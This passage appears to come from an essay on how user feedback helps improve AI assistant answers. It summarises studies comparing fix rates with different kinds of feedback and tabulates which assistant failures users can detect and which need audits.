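Users' feedback still has value. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that measures of an answer's quality don't fully capture the user's perspective, which is why search companies have long treated satisfaction as the gold standard.

There is evidence that users also notice mistakes that automatic judges miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model damage each of 500 good answers in four separate ways, such as by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Another model then tried to improve each damaged answer, with or without simulated user feedback. The table shows how often it fixed the error and includes a smaller test of vaguer feedback.

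| Feedback | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row resembles a thumbs-down, and it gave about a third of the benefit of a full explanation. A company that keeps only thumbs-down clicks loses much of the information its users could give.

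In real conversations, feedback raised the share of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. A strong AI judge then compared the two answers in cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. It rated the fixed answer better in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Ties count as failures, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The figures for real conversations are also less certain because the automatic check for fixes agreed only weakly with human annotators.

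An earlier paper, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), reported less encouraging results. It studied comments that people make in ordinary conversation, such as requests for clarification. Using the content of these comments improved models on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such disappointing results come partly from automatic judges that reward style over corrections. Their evidence makes this plausible, but they only tested revising individual answers, so we don't yet know whether training on the feedback would bring the same gains.

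How much feedback can reveal depends on what the user can know. In the tests with inserted errors, the simulated user always knew what was wrong because the model that damaged the answer also wrote the feedback. A real user might notice reversed logic in a program that won't run, but would often miss a deleted detail.

| Question | Can the user usually tell? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant understand my request? | Yes | – |
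| Did the tone and length suit me? | Yes | – |
| Does the laptop edit video well? | Yes, after using it | Product tests |
| Did the assistant leave out a cheaper laptop? | Only by searching separately | An independent price list |
| Would the advice change if another brand paid? | No | A consistency audit |
| What would I have bought without the advice? | Not reliably | A randomised trial |

Users can also help with the audits' main weakness, which is that auditors have to know what to test. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 buyers later find the cheaper laptop and write to complain. Their complaints would barely change the average rating, but if most of them mention brand A, an auditor knows which commission to swap first.
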